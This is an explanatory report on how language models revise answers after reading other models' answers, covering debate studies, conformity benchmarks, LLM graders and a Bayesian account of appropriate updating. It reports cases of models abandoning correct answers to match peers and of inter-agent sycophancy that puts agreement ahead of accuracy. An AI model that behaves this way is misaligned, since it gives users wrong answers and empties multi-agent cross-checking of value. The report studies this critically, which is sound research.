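# Measuring appropriate versus excessive belief revision between interacting models

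## What it means for one model to revise its answer after seeing another's

Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, often work in groups where each model answers the same question, reads what the others wrote, and answers again. Designers hope the models will catch one another's mistakes. But a model that changes its answer after reading another's may have treated that answer as evidence or merely gone along with it, and the changed answer looks the same in both cases. In this report, the *receiver* is the model that answers, reads a message and answers again, and a *peer* is the model, real or simulated, whose message it reads.

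The two cases are hard to separate, as a puzzle about birds shows. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, clues about the order of five birds on a branch. The robin is second from the right and to the left of the crow, so the crow must be at the right-hand end. Alone, the model got this wrong. In a separate query, the prompt also showed six other players all choosing the crow, and the model chose it too. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had seen all six players pick that option and "thought it must be correct and followed suit."

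Part of that sentence describes using the other players' answers as evidence. Agreement among six players is, other things being equal, a reason to think their answer is correct, and a receiver that cannot solve the puzzle does well to use it. The rest describes going along with the group, and the model mentions peer pressure later in the same reply. Its reasoning after the fact doesn't help much in telling the two apart either. Llama3-70B had done better by deferring to the group than it did when it reasoned for itself. It worked through the clues again, wrote down an order with the crow at the right-hand end, and then said it would now choose the cardinal, which is wrong.

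In the strict sense, *conformity* is moving toward a peer's answer by more than the peer's message justifies as evidence. A transcript alone doesn't show how much weight the agreement of six unfamiliar peers deserves, so judging this requires a standard such as Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a given piece of evidence should shift a probability. Many studies use the word more loosely, for any movement toward peers.

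### The two-step test and multi-agent debate

In most experiments on this question, the receiver answers alone, then answers the same question again, this time with a peer's answer attached, and the experimenter compares the two answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a simple version of this on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their second prompt repeats the question and its options, states that four other AI assistants have answered, and lists four short assertions such as "I believe it is A." These assertions are *stances*, or answers without reasons, and the assistants are *scripted peers* because the experimenters wrote their answers. When the receiver's first answer was right, the four assert a wrong option, and otherwise they assert the right one.

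Studies differ in whether the receiver sees its first answer before giving its second. Neither Hussain and Nielbo's basic prompt nor the bird puzzle's shows it. The two answers come from separate queries, so the "revision" exists only in the experimenter's comparison. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the receiver's earlier answer in the second prompt, above the answers of four peers, and asks the receiver to reconsider. This is closer to a change of mind in the ordinary sense, but a request to reconsider can itself lead a model to change its answer, even when it sees no peer answers. Re-ask controls measure how often that happens.

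*Multi-agent debate* runs the same loop with live peers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out the procedure, which they take from work by Yilun Du and colleagues (2023):

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent then receives the question, its own previous response and the other agents' previous responses, and writes a new one. The prompt offers the others' reasoning "as additional advice".
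3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds, after which a majority vote decides the group's answer.

Wynn and colleagues ran two such rounds with groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each agent in a debate is both receiver and peer. By the second round, the messages it reads have been influenced by its own earlier message, so an experimenter can no longer cleanly tell which agent influenced which. Scripted peers avoid that problem but are less realistic, because real peers don't deliberately choose a wrong answer and repeat it through four agents.

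### How experimenters read an answer

The simplest way to determine a model's answer is to read the text it writes. Hussain and Nielbo restrict most multiple-choice replies to a single letter and have another model judge whether free-form answers are correct. Each query yields one answer, which doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one.

Repeated sampling recovers some of that. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a setting called *temperature* governs how the software picks among them. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so asking the same question many times gives an estimate of the model's distribution over answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, did this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic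 and Google, asking each question 100 times alone and 100 times for each size of group. One question asked for the missing word in a sentence about a student who cannot shake a feeling of ______ on seeing trigonometry in an exam. The options were "anxiety", "unease" and two poor fits. GPT-6 Sol never chose "unease" when asked alone, but it did so in 60% of trials when one other participant had chosen it and in 96% when two had. The method requires many queries and is a little coarse, since a share near one half, estimated from 100 draws, has a standard error of about five percentage points.

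When the software exposes token probabilities, an experimenter can read them directly. Hao and colleagues find the token that states the final answer in a GPT-4o reply and take the probability the model gave it. They point out that, because the model writes its reasoning first, this probability measures how firmly the answer follows from that reasoning, not how sure the model was beforehand. Across 24,500 first answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the probability averaged about 92% for correct answers and was only slightly lower, at 87%, for wrong ones.

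Many studies set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes deliberate randomness, but the model can still give different answers to the same prompt. Hao and colleagues put 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five identically prompted copies of GPT-4o at temperature zero, and the copies disagreed on 1,048 before any contact between them. Copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct disagreed on only 67, so the instability depends heavily on the model and perhaps on how its provider runs it. A likely cause is rounding in parallel computation, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and therefore the reasoning that follows. Temperature zero also hides how close the choice was, because a receiver that favors an answer 51 to 49 outputs the same letter as one that favors it 99 to 1.

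### Flips, transitions and belief revision

"Changing one's answer" can mean two things. A *flip* is a change in the receiver's chosen answer between its first and second response. A *belief revision* is a change in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, whether or not the chosen answer changes. With two possible answers, a receiver whose probability for its first answer falls from 51% to 49% has flipped after a very small revision, while a fall from 99% to 60% is a large revision without a flip.

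The exam sentence is a real example of the second kind. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had GPT-6 Sol choose between "dread", its most common word for the blank, and "unease". It chose "unease" 0% of the time when alone, 28% with two other participants and 43% with ten. "Dread" remained the most frequent choice in all three conditions, so an experimenter who recorded only the top answer would have seen no change.

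Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found something similar in debates on opinion questions. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to its chosen option hardly changed after a peer's pushback, but when Qian asked the model to rate its own earlier statement, its most likely rating dropped from complete to mostly agreement in 46 of 55 cases. A second model, Inkling, rarely changed on either measure. A rating of one's earlier text isn't a probability over answers, but the result suggests that a model can shift somewhat without changing its choice. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) raises the reverse case, in which a receiver switches to its peers' answer without becoming more certain that the new answer is right.

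For questions with one correct answer, Hao and colleagues sort flips into three transitions: *correct to wrong*, which is harmful; *wrong to correct*, which is beneficial; and *wrong to wrong*, which replaces one error with another. Wrong-to-wrong flips don't change accuracy, so a study that reports only accuracy misses them, even though the model may have been following a peer.

The usual rates take different denominators. The *harmful revision rate* is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the *beneficial revision rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct; *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses the names "vulnerability rate" and "recovery rate". If a receiver starts with accuracy *a*, and *h* and *b* are its harmful and beneficial rates, its accuracy after seeing peers is

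*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

A receiver that starts at 80% accuracy, loses 10% of its correct answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones ends at 78%, even though its beneficial rate is three times its harmful rate. At that starting accuracy, the beneficial rate must be four times the harmful rate to break even. The two rates are also measured on different questions. Those a model gets wrong alone are generally harder, and a gap between the rates may partly reflect that.

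### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when studying people. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked subjects which of three lines matched a standard line, after several confederates who were in on the experiment had answered. On most trials the confederates all named the same wrong line. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou note that because the task was easy, a subject's wrong answer could readily be attributed to social pressure when it matched the group's. Subjects conformed less when the group was smaller or when someone in it dissented.

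In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard described two ways a group can produce such an answer. Under *informational influence*, a person treats what others say as evidence about the world, so they may doubt their own eyes and name the wrong line. Under *normative influence*, a person still sees which line matches but names the same wrong line for social reasons, such as not wanting to stand out.

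Weng and colleagues adapted Asch's design for language models. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning and language questions. The receiver always answers last, after six scripted peers with human first names who by default all give the same answer. It answers each question in five settings: alone; with peers who are right; with peers who are wrong; with peers who were right in five earlier rounds and are now wrong ("Trust"); and with peers who were wrong in five earlier rounds and are now right ("Doubt"). In the wrong-peer, Trust and Doubt settings, the "conformity rate" is the share of questions the receiver got right alone and wrong in that setting, so it measures harmful revision. In the correct-peer setting, it measures beneficial revision.

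When six peers gave wrong answers, Llama3.1-70B abandoned 9% of its correct answers and Qwen2-7B about 95%. The average rate for the largest model in each of five series, including GPT-4o and Llama3.1-405B, was 23.5% with wrong peers, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

Those last two figures need careful interpretation. A peer with a good record deserves more weight than a stranger, so a higher rate under Trust than with unknown wrong peers is roughly what we should expect from sensible use of evidence. Under Doubt the peers are right, so a receiver that goes wrong has moved away from them, which is hard to call conformity. Some models moved away from their peers even without a record to go on. On BenchForm's navigation puzzles, which have two options, Llama3.1-70B contradicted the group almost every time, scoring 57.7% alone, 8.3% with six correct peers and 96.7% with six wrong ones.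 Weng and colleagues conclude that every model they tested tends to conform, but their main measure is the absolute size of the change in accuracy, which also counts movement away from the peers as conformity. They also ran the solo and group queries separately with random sampling, so some of the changed answers would have changed without any peers.

What a model reports about its susceptibility to influence does not necessarily match how it behaves. Weng and colleagues asked two models which kind of influence was at work in 514 cases that the researchers had classed as conforming. Llama3-70B reported the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260. Yet with six unknown peers giving wrong answers, Qwen2-72B had lost about 29% of its correct answers, twice the share that Llama3-70B lost.

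Deutsch and Gerard's terms, informational and normative influence, therefore apply to models only as descriptions of behaviour. Normative influence requires someone who cares what the group thinks, and an answer from a model in a fresh session is no evidence that the model does. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou say they use the two terms as labels and do not claim that a model feels social pressure. They call a shift informational when the model moves toward a word it already writes on its own in at least 5% of trials, and closer to normative when it moves toward a word it never wrote in 100 trials. Hao and colleagues instead draw the distinction between following peers who give only their answers and following peers who also give reasons.

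Neither line isolates why a model revises its answer. A competent peer's answer is evidence even without reasons attached, and a model may also rate a proposed word as a good fit even if it never produces that word unprompted. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's results point toward the second explanation. Across their six models, ten unanimous participants raised the share of answers using the group's word by 49 percentage points when the model also used that word itself. For words the model never wrote, the rise was 30 points when the meaning was close to that of its favourite word, 24 when it was somewhat similar and zero when it was far off. The far-off words, such as "excitement" for the student facing trigonometry, are the experiment's closest equivalent to Asch's plainly wrong line, and the models almost never followed the group in those cases.

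## What agreement and answer changes in debates can and cannot show

Studies of multi-agent debate usually start by measuring how often the agents agree, how soon they agree, how many answers change, and how many of those changes go toward the majority. All four are easy to get from a transcript, but none shows why the agents agreed. The numbers can be the same whether the agents corrected errors, copied each other, or shared the same mistakes from the start.

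### Four counts and what can produce them

The *agreement rate* is the share of questions on which all agents give the same answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agreement arises without any contact. Three copies of a model answered the same questions under two conditions. In debate, each copy reads the others' previous responses along with its own. In reflection, a re-ask control repeated over several rounds, each copy reads only its own. After twelve rounds on 600 questions, debating copies of Qwen3.5-9B agreed 99.3% of the time, and reflecting copies agreed 83.6% of the time. The copies share their training, so they know the same facts and make many of the same mistakes. In 8.8% of cases, the reflecting copies were unanimous and wrong.

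*Time to consensus* is the number of rounds a group needs before everyone gives the same answer. A group may agree quickly because one agent found an error and the others checked it, or because the others adopted the first confident answer they read. In Batra and colleagues' study, 70% of Llama-3.1-8B groups made no further change after the first turn of debate, compared with 14% under reflection. Contact with other agents evidently makes answers settle sooner, but the speed alone doesn't show which of these happened.

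A *flip count* mixes influence with instability. A receiver may change its answer because a peer persuaded it, or because it reached a different answer when it worked through the question again. Identical copies of GPT-4o often give different answers before any contact with each other.

The *share of agents joining the majority* can overstate how often agents go along with their peers. The majority is often right, so a dissenter that ignores its peers and solves the problem correctly the second time also joins it. Batra and colleagues looked at debates that began with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity. Qwen3.5-9B groups settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time, whether they ended up right or wrong. The two rates were also close for Gemma-4-E4B groups (82% and 84%). Only Llama-3.1-8B groups showed a large difference, following the initial majority 80% of the time when they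 ended up wrong and 64% when they ended up right.

### Why debates seem to destroy more right answers than they repair

If the correct answers are known, one can also count answer changes by direction. Many debates show more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but this does not necessarily mean that debate pulls models toward error.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Asked again, with no peers involved, it abandons 10% of its answers at random, losing 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With two options per question, all 20 wrong answers become right; with four options and a random new choice, about seven do. Because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, the model makes 80 harmful flips and only about 7 to 20 beneficial ones, even though it abandons right and wrong answers at the same rate.

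Using rates instead of counts removes only part of the problem. With two options, the harmful and beneficial revision rates in this example are both 10%. With four, the harmful rate is still 10% but the beneficial rate is about 3%, because only one of the three options a model can switch to from a wrong answer is correct. On four-option questions, random switching lowers the accuracy of any model that scores above 25%, the score expected from guessing.

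Wynn and colleagues studied debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and their paper is a standard reference for the view that debate can do harm. They found more flips from correct to incorrect than the reverse, but that balance depends partly on how many answers were correct to begin with. GPT-4o-mini alone solved 93% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, so it had almost fourteen correct answers that could flip for every incorrect one. Even Mistral-7B, which scored 34% on the four-option benchmark MMLU, was far enough above the 25% expected from guessing that random answer changes would tend to lower its accuracy.

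Their group accuracy results are better evidence, because they compare the majority vote after debate with the majority vote on the agents' first answers. They tested ten combinations of the three models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. It rose in the other nine, six of them on GSM8K. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU. Many of the other changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, which come from five samples of 100 questions each.

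Still, Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so their study can't separate the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of answering again. Batra and colleagues included such a condition, and Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy when it reflected without peers. Some of the accuracy loss in Wynn and colleagues' Llama groups may have come from answering again.

Wynn and colleagues also found that an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely as more agents did. They read this as social influence, but a receiver that treated its peers purely as evidence would show the same pattern, because two agents disagreeing with it is a better reason for doubt than one. Question difficulty contributes too, since an answer that nobody else gives often belongs to a hard question, where the receiver's own answer is less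 stable. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared twelve models on nine tasks and found that each model tended to follow the group most on the tasks that the other eleven found hardest. This result fits both a model that relies on others when it is unsure and one that gives in when it has little support for its own answer.

Wynn and colleagues tried to separate agents' tendency to agree from their efforts to answer correctly by borrowing an idea from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total payoff. The prompt didn't significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases it increased them. This result doesn't explain why the flips happen. The agents' tendency to agree may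 have been too strong for the instruction to overcome. Or they may have already been trying to answer correctly and taken their peers' answers as help, in which case the instruction wouldn't have changed their goal. The analogy with paid respondents is also loose, because no agent ever received a payoff.

### What contact adds: the comparison with reflection

Batra and colleagues use the reflection control to identify how reading peers' responses affects the group. They tested three open-weight models on 2,400 questions covering knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. Debates ran for three rounds in the main experiment.

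| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (interval includes zero) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Unanimity after 12 rounds of debate, questions with initial disagreement | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same after 12 rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

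The accuracy gains are small. The table covers only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer, because the software scored unreadable answers as wrong, and first answers were unreadable more often than later ones. Including unreadable answers gives debate a gain of about three points, much of which reflects formatting. Hao and colleagues similarly found that majority votes were about equally accurate with and without peers. Llama's small average change combines a rise from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions with a fall from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

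Unanimous errors increased in all three models. Llama-3.1-8B groups were unanimously wrong on 11.8% of questions after reflection and on 19.2% after debate. Much of the increase seems to come from dissenters joining wrong majorities. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups each ended unanimous on that answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection. A language model wrote some of the moral questions and some true-or-false questions about common misconceptions. Answers to those questions count as wrong if they differ from the assigned label, and there is no record that a person independently checked those labels.

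When a dissenter gives in to a wrong majority, the group's vote stays wrong, so accuracy can stay level or even rise a little while unanimous errors become more common. Readers then lose the 2–1 split that would have given them a reason to check the answer.

### How three agents can amount to one voter

Batra and colleagues express this loss as a number of *effective independent voters*. Give each agent a score of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. If three agents' scores are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/3. If instead every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents whose average would vary by the same amount:

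*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Three uncorrelated agents count as three independent voters. If the correlation between them is ρ = 0.5, they count as one and a half. Agents that are always right or wrong together have ρ = 1 and count as one voter, however many there are.

The researchers estimate ρ with an intra-class correlation, which compares how much correctness varies between questions with how much it varies among the three agents on the same question. Differences in question difficulty raise this correlation even when the agents have no contact, since all three tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Across all questions with a reference answer, groups that only reflected for three rounds were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters, depending on the model, while groups that debated were equivalent to 1.07.

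The gap between reflecting and debating groups is clearer on questions where the agents first disagreed. After twelve rounds, reflecting groups were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, and debating groups to 1.02 to 1.07. By the formula, these values imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for agents that reflected without contact and 0.9 or more for agents that debated.

This is strong evidence that agreement among three debating agents in a final vote is worth little more than a single opinion, at least for small models like these in groups made of copies. It is much weaker evidence of conformity in the strict sense, because three ideal reasoners who shared all their evidence would also reach the same answers and count as one voter. The extra unanimous errors don't establish conformity either, because a dissenter that sensibly defers to a majority will sometimes adopt its mistakes.

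### Consensus with nothing to be right about

Groups of models can also reach complete agreement when the question has no content. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) simulates groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two options, "k" and "z". Half the agents start with each option. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of the others under random names with the option each supports, and asks it to choose one of the two options. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt doesn't include its own current choice. The software also swaps the two letters at random to cancel any bias toward one of them.

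For nine of the ten models, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, one curve describes the result well. If *m* is the lead of the first option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters as a share of the group, the probability that an agent picks the first option is

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The researchers call β the *majority force*. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. When the group is split 60–40, an agent picks the more popular option about 60% of the time if β is 1 and about 77% of the time if β is 3. The same equation describes atoms in a simple model of a magnet, and physicists' results for that model give the condition for consensus. A group of *N* agents agrees quickly if β is above about half the natural logarithm of *N*. This threshold is about 2 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand. Below it, the group agrees only through an unlikely series of random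 choices, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full consensus in all 20 runs, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. For most models, the pull toward the majority opinion weakens as the group grows, so each has a size limit beyond which consensus becomes unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they timed a group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried.

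*Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The study also shows that unanimity among a thousand agents can reflect only the order in which they looked at one another. In the study, the time to consensus depends only on the majority force and the size of the group.

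This result doesn't show models giving up well-founded answers. An agent that cannot see its earlier choice has no view to defend, and following the crowd does no harm when the options are equally good. The effect was also weaker when the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", because agents preferred "yes" so strongly that they didn't reliably join even a unanimous group.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) later tested meaningful options by having agents choose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When enough agents started with biological sex classification, groups running the same model settled on that instead. This reversal didn't occur with Llama 3.1 8B. So in some models, a group's consensus may reflect which side started ahead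 rather than which side the model would favor, and the final agreement alone doesn't indicate which.

### Asking another model whether an agent was sycophantic

Counts of answers don't show how each agent reached its answer, so some researchers have another model read the debate and assess this. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) study *sycophancy* between agents in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B in groups of two and three, with and without a judge that picks the final answer.

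Their *disagreement collapse rate* covers debates that start with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. It is the share of those debates that don't end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. Two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA reached 86%. Despite its name, the rate also includes disagreements that simply continue when there is no judge. Two agents that never change their answers would score 100%, the same as two that always settle on the wrong one. A judge has to choose a side, so no disagreement can remain open. This may partly explain why adding a judge cut the rate for two Qwen agents from 82% to 41% while accuracy rose by only three points.

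A *sycophancy score* is meant to capture why agents change their answers. GPT-5-mini reads the dialogue and rates each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the settings on CommonsenseQA, the score correlates at 0.902 with the *negative agreement rate*, which is meant to capture how often agents abandon correct answers during disagreements. For judges, the score's correlation with the collapse rate is 0.639. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents who go from right to wrong tend to do so through superficial agreement.

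The correlation doesn't establish that. The grader is instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, so an agent that adopts a peer's answer can raise both numbers at once. It would also help to know how the grader rates agents that copied a *correct* answer. If it rates them as sycophantic as agents that copied a wrong one, the score measures copying, whether or not copying was a good idea.

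Yao and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the agents' instructions directly. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even at the expense of accuracy, and tried every pairing. Two Qwen agents scored lowest on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but scores across the 45 pairings ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87%, and with that many pairings some spread would appear by chance. When Llama was paired with Qwen on the harder MMLU-Pro, the best and worst prompt pairings were 5.9 points apart. The best pairings often combined an agreeable agent with an independent one. These results suggest that instructing agents to be agreeable can reduce accuracy somewhat, but they don't show how agreeable models are without such instructions.

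### The grader's own exposure to the peers

A grader that reads the debate sees the peers' answers, which may affect its rating. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. A model answered a question in a few sentences, saw the views of six scripted peers and answered again. Six graders then rated the truthfulness of the revised answer from 1 to 5, once without the peers' messages and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from the grader.

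The graders' ratings moved in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it was shown that all peers were right and lower ratings when all were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. An experimenter who showed the graders the debate would therefore find that wrong peers do more harm if Mistral grades the answers and less if GPT-4o grades the same answers. Averaging the ratings across graders could cancel out these shifts.

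The graders' ratings weren't very reliable even without the peers' messages. Agreement among the four open-weight graders was 0.235, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32 when the graders worked unaided, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they could see the correct answer.

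These graders were rating truth, whereas Yao and colleagues used a different model to rate sycophancy, so the effect may not be the same size there. Hiding the peers' messages wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can judge whether an agent echoed its peers without reading what they wrote. A workable check would be to keep the agent's response the same and replace the peers' messages with ones that reach the same answer through better or worse reasoning. If the rating changes with the quality of the peers' messages, it isn't measuring the agent's behavior.

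### Debates without a known answer

In debates on policy or politics there may be no correct answer with which to compare anything. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose scoring the process instead. Agents state a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each round, and a grader that sees the earlier turns rates the reasoning behind every message from 0 to 1. Four measures follow:

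- *Engagement* is the average size of an agent's change of position from one round to the next, multiplied by the rating of its reasoning.
- *Responsiveness* credits an agent for moving closer to the average position that the others held in the previous round, again weighted by its reasoning.
- *Influence asymmetry* is 0 when all agents draw others toward their positions equally and 1 when a single agent does all of it.
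- *Balance* is high when positions converge gradually and low when they converge in one jump or swing back and forth.

For multiple-choice questions, responsiveness means switching to an answer with more support among the other agents. A study of conformity would count the same switch as conforming. Only the grader's rating of the reasoning distinguishes responsiveness from conformity, so the measure has all the weaknesses of graders.

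Pitre and colleagues' own checks partly support this. They instructed GPT-4o agents to misbehave in particular ways and recorded how far each measure dropped. Dogmatic agents reduced engagement by 81%, and agents that ignored one another reduced responsiveness by 79%, as intended. Agents told to agree without evidence reduced engagement by 64%, but they reduced responsiveness, the measure closest to conformity, by only 31%.

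Human annotators compared pairs of debates on city planning and politics, and preferred the one with the higher combined score 70% to 75% of the time. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choice only 51% to 57% of the time, barely above chance. But the instructions had asked annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so the result shows that the formulas match those ideas. It provides little evidence about whether the agents revised their views as much as the arguments justified.

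On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, where the answers are known, the combined score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57. When the initial majority was wrong, agents recovered the right answer in 74% of high-scoring debates and 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless agents change their answers, and engagement and responsiveness both rise when agents change their answers.

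The measures also give some good debates poor scores. If one agent of three points out a decisive fact and the other two accept it at once, balance falls to about zero and influence asymmetry reaches its maximum. Pitre and colleagues reasonably restrict their framework to settings where every agent has a distinct contribution to make and none already knows the answer. In those settings, the scores can help identify a debate in which nobody listened or one agent took over, but they can't show whether a change of position was warranted.

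### What a record of a debate can establish

With an answer key, debate records show whether the group's vote got better or worse, how often all the agents ended up wrong, and whose initial answer prevailed. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a debating system. They don't need to know why three agents agree if the agreement provides only about as much evidence as one vote.

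The record can sometimes also show that an answer came from a peer. If a receiver drops its own result on an arithmetic problem and gives a peer's wrong figure of 417, an independent error producing the same number is unlikely. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible answers, so a single match is weaker evidence, but a pattern over many questions is still informative. When Hussain and Nielbo showed receivers a unanimous wrong answer, the answers that replaced correct ones were concentrated on the option the peers had named rather than spread across the remaining options.

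Knowing that a model took its answer from a peer doesn't show whether taking it was a mistake. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues that a test applied after a revision can separate harmful from beneficial changes only by detecting which answer is correct. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a change between a right and a wrong answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. As a partial aid, the paper suggests having the receiving model state in advance what would justify changing its answer. In a preliminary audit, this exposed some harmful revisions whose stated reasons didn't match the conditions the model had given earlier.

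However, a revision can be harmful without being excessive. Suppose a peer is right 90% of the time on some kind of question, a receiver is right 60% of the time, and the receiver adopts the peer's answer whenever they differ. The receiver will give up some correct answers, each a harmful flip, but the policy is still good because it raises the receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90%. Whether a particular revision went too far depends on how reliable the peer was, how sure the receiver had reason to be, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. A transcript normally records none of these.

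## How far a peer's answer should move a rational model

Bayes' rule shows how far a receiver should move, given its own confidence, the peer's reliability and the mistakes the peer tends to make. The rule is simplest when written in *odds*, the ratio between two probabilities. For a receiver comparing answer B with answer A,

odds of B over A after the message = odds before × (probability of the message if B is right ÷ probability of the message if A is right).

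The fraction in parentheses is the *likelihood ratio*. If the peer would have sent the same message whichever answer was right, the ratio is 1 and the receiver should not change its probabilities. If the message is three times as probable when B is right, the odds of B should triple. With only two possible answers, this raises the probability of B from 50% to 75%, or from 5% to about 14%, depending on where the receiver started.

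### The formula for a bare answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out this ratio for a message that contains only an answer. The sender may be another model, a user or a tool such as a calculator. Let *r* be its reliability, the probability that the answer it gives is right. Let ν(*v* | *y*) be the probability that it names *v* when the right answer is *y* and it makes a mistake. The peer then names *v* with probability *r* if *v* is right, and with probability (1 − *r*)ν(*v* | *y*) if *y* is right. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the shift in log-odds from *y* toward *v*:

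shift = log[*r* / (1 − *r*)] − log ν(*v* | *y*).

The shift is larger when the peer is more reliable and when it rarely gives this particular answer by mistake. The formula doesn't include the receiver's earlier opinion of *v*, because the odds before the message already reflect it. A receiver that gives the peer's answer extra weight because it already found that answer plausible counts the same evidence twice.

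Suppose a receiver gives four options, A to D, probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and a peer of reliability 0.8 answers B. If the peer spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would name B with probability 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067, when A is right. The likelihood ratio for B over A is 0.8 ÷ 0.067, or about 12. This raises the odds of B over A from 0.21 to about 2.6, so the receiver should switch to B.

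Now suppose B is a common mistake that accounts for 90% of the peer's errors when A is right. The peer would then name B with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if A were right, so the ratio is only about 4.4 and A remains slightly more probable than B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After, with errors spread evenly | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
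| After, with B as the usual mistake when A is right | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The peer has the same accuracy and gives the same answer in both cases, but the receiver should change its answer in only one. Switching and staying are equally good when the peer names B in about 86% of the errors it makes when A is right. A single number for trust in the peer is enough only if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, which is unlikely on multiple-choice tests because their writers usually try to include at least one tempting wrong option. An experimenter who knows only how often a peer is right therefore can't always tell whether the receiver was justified in changing its answer.

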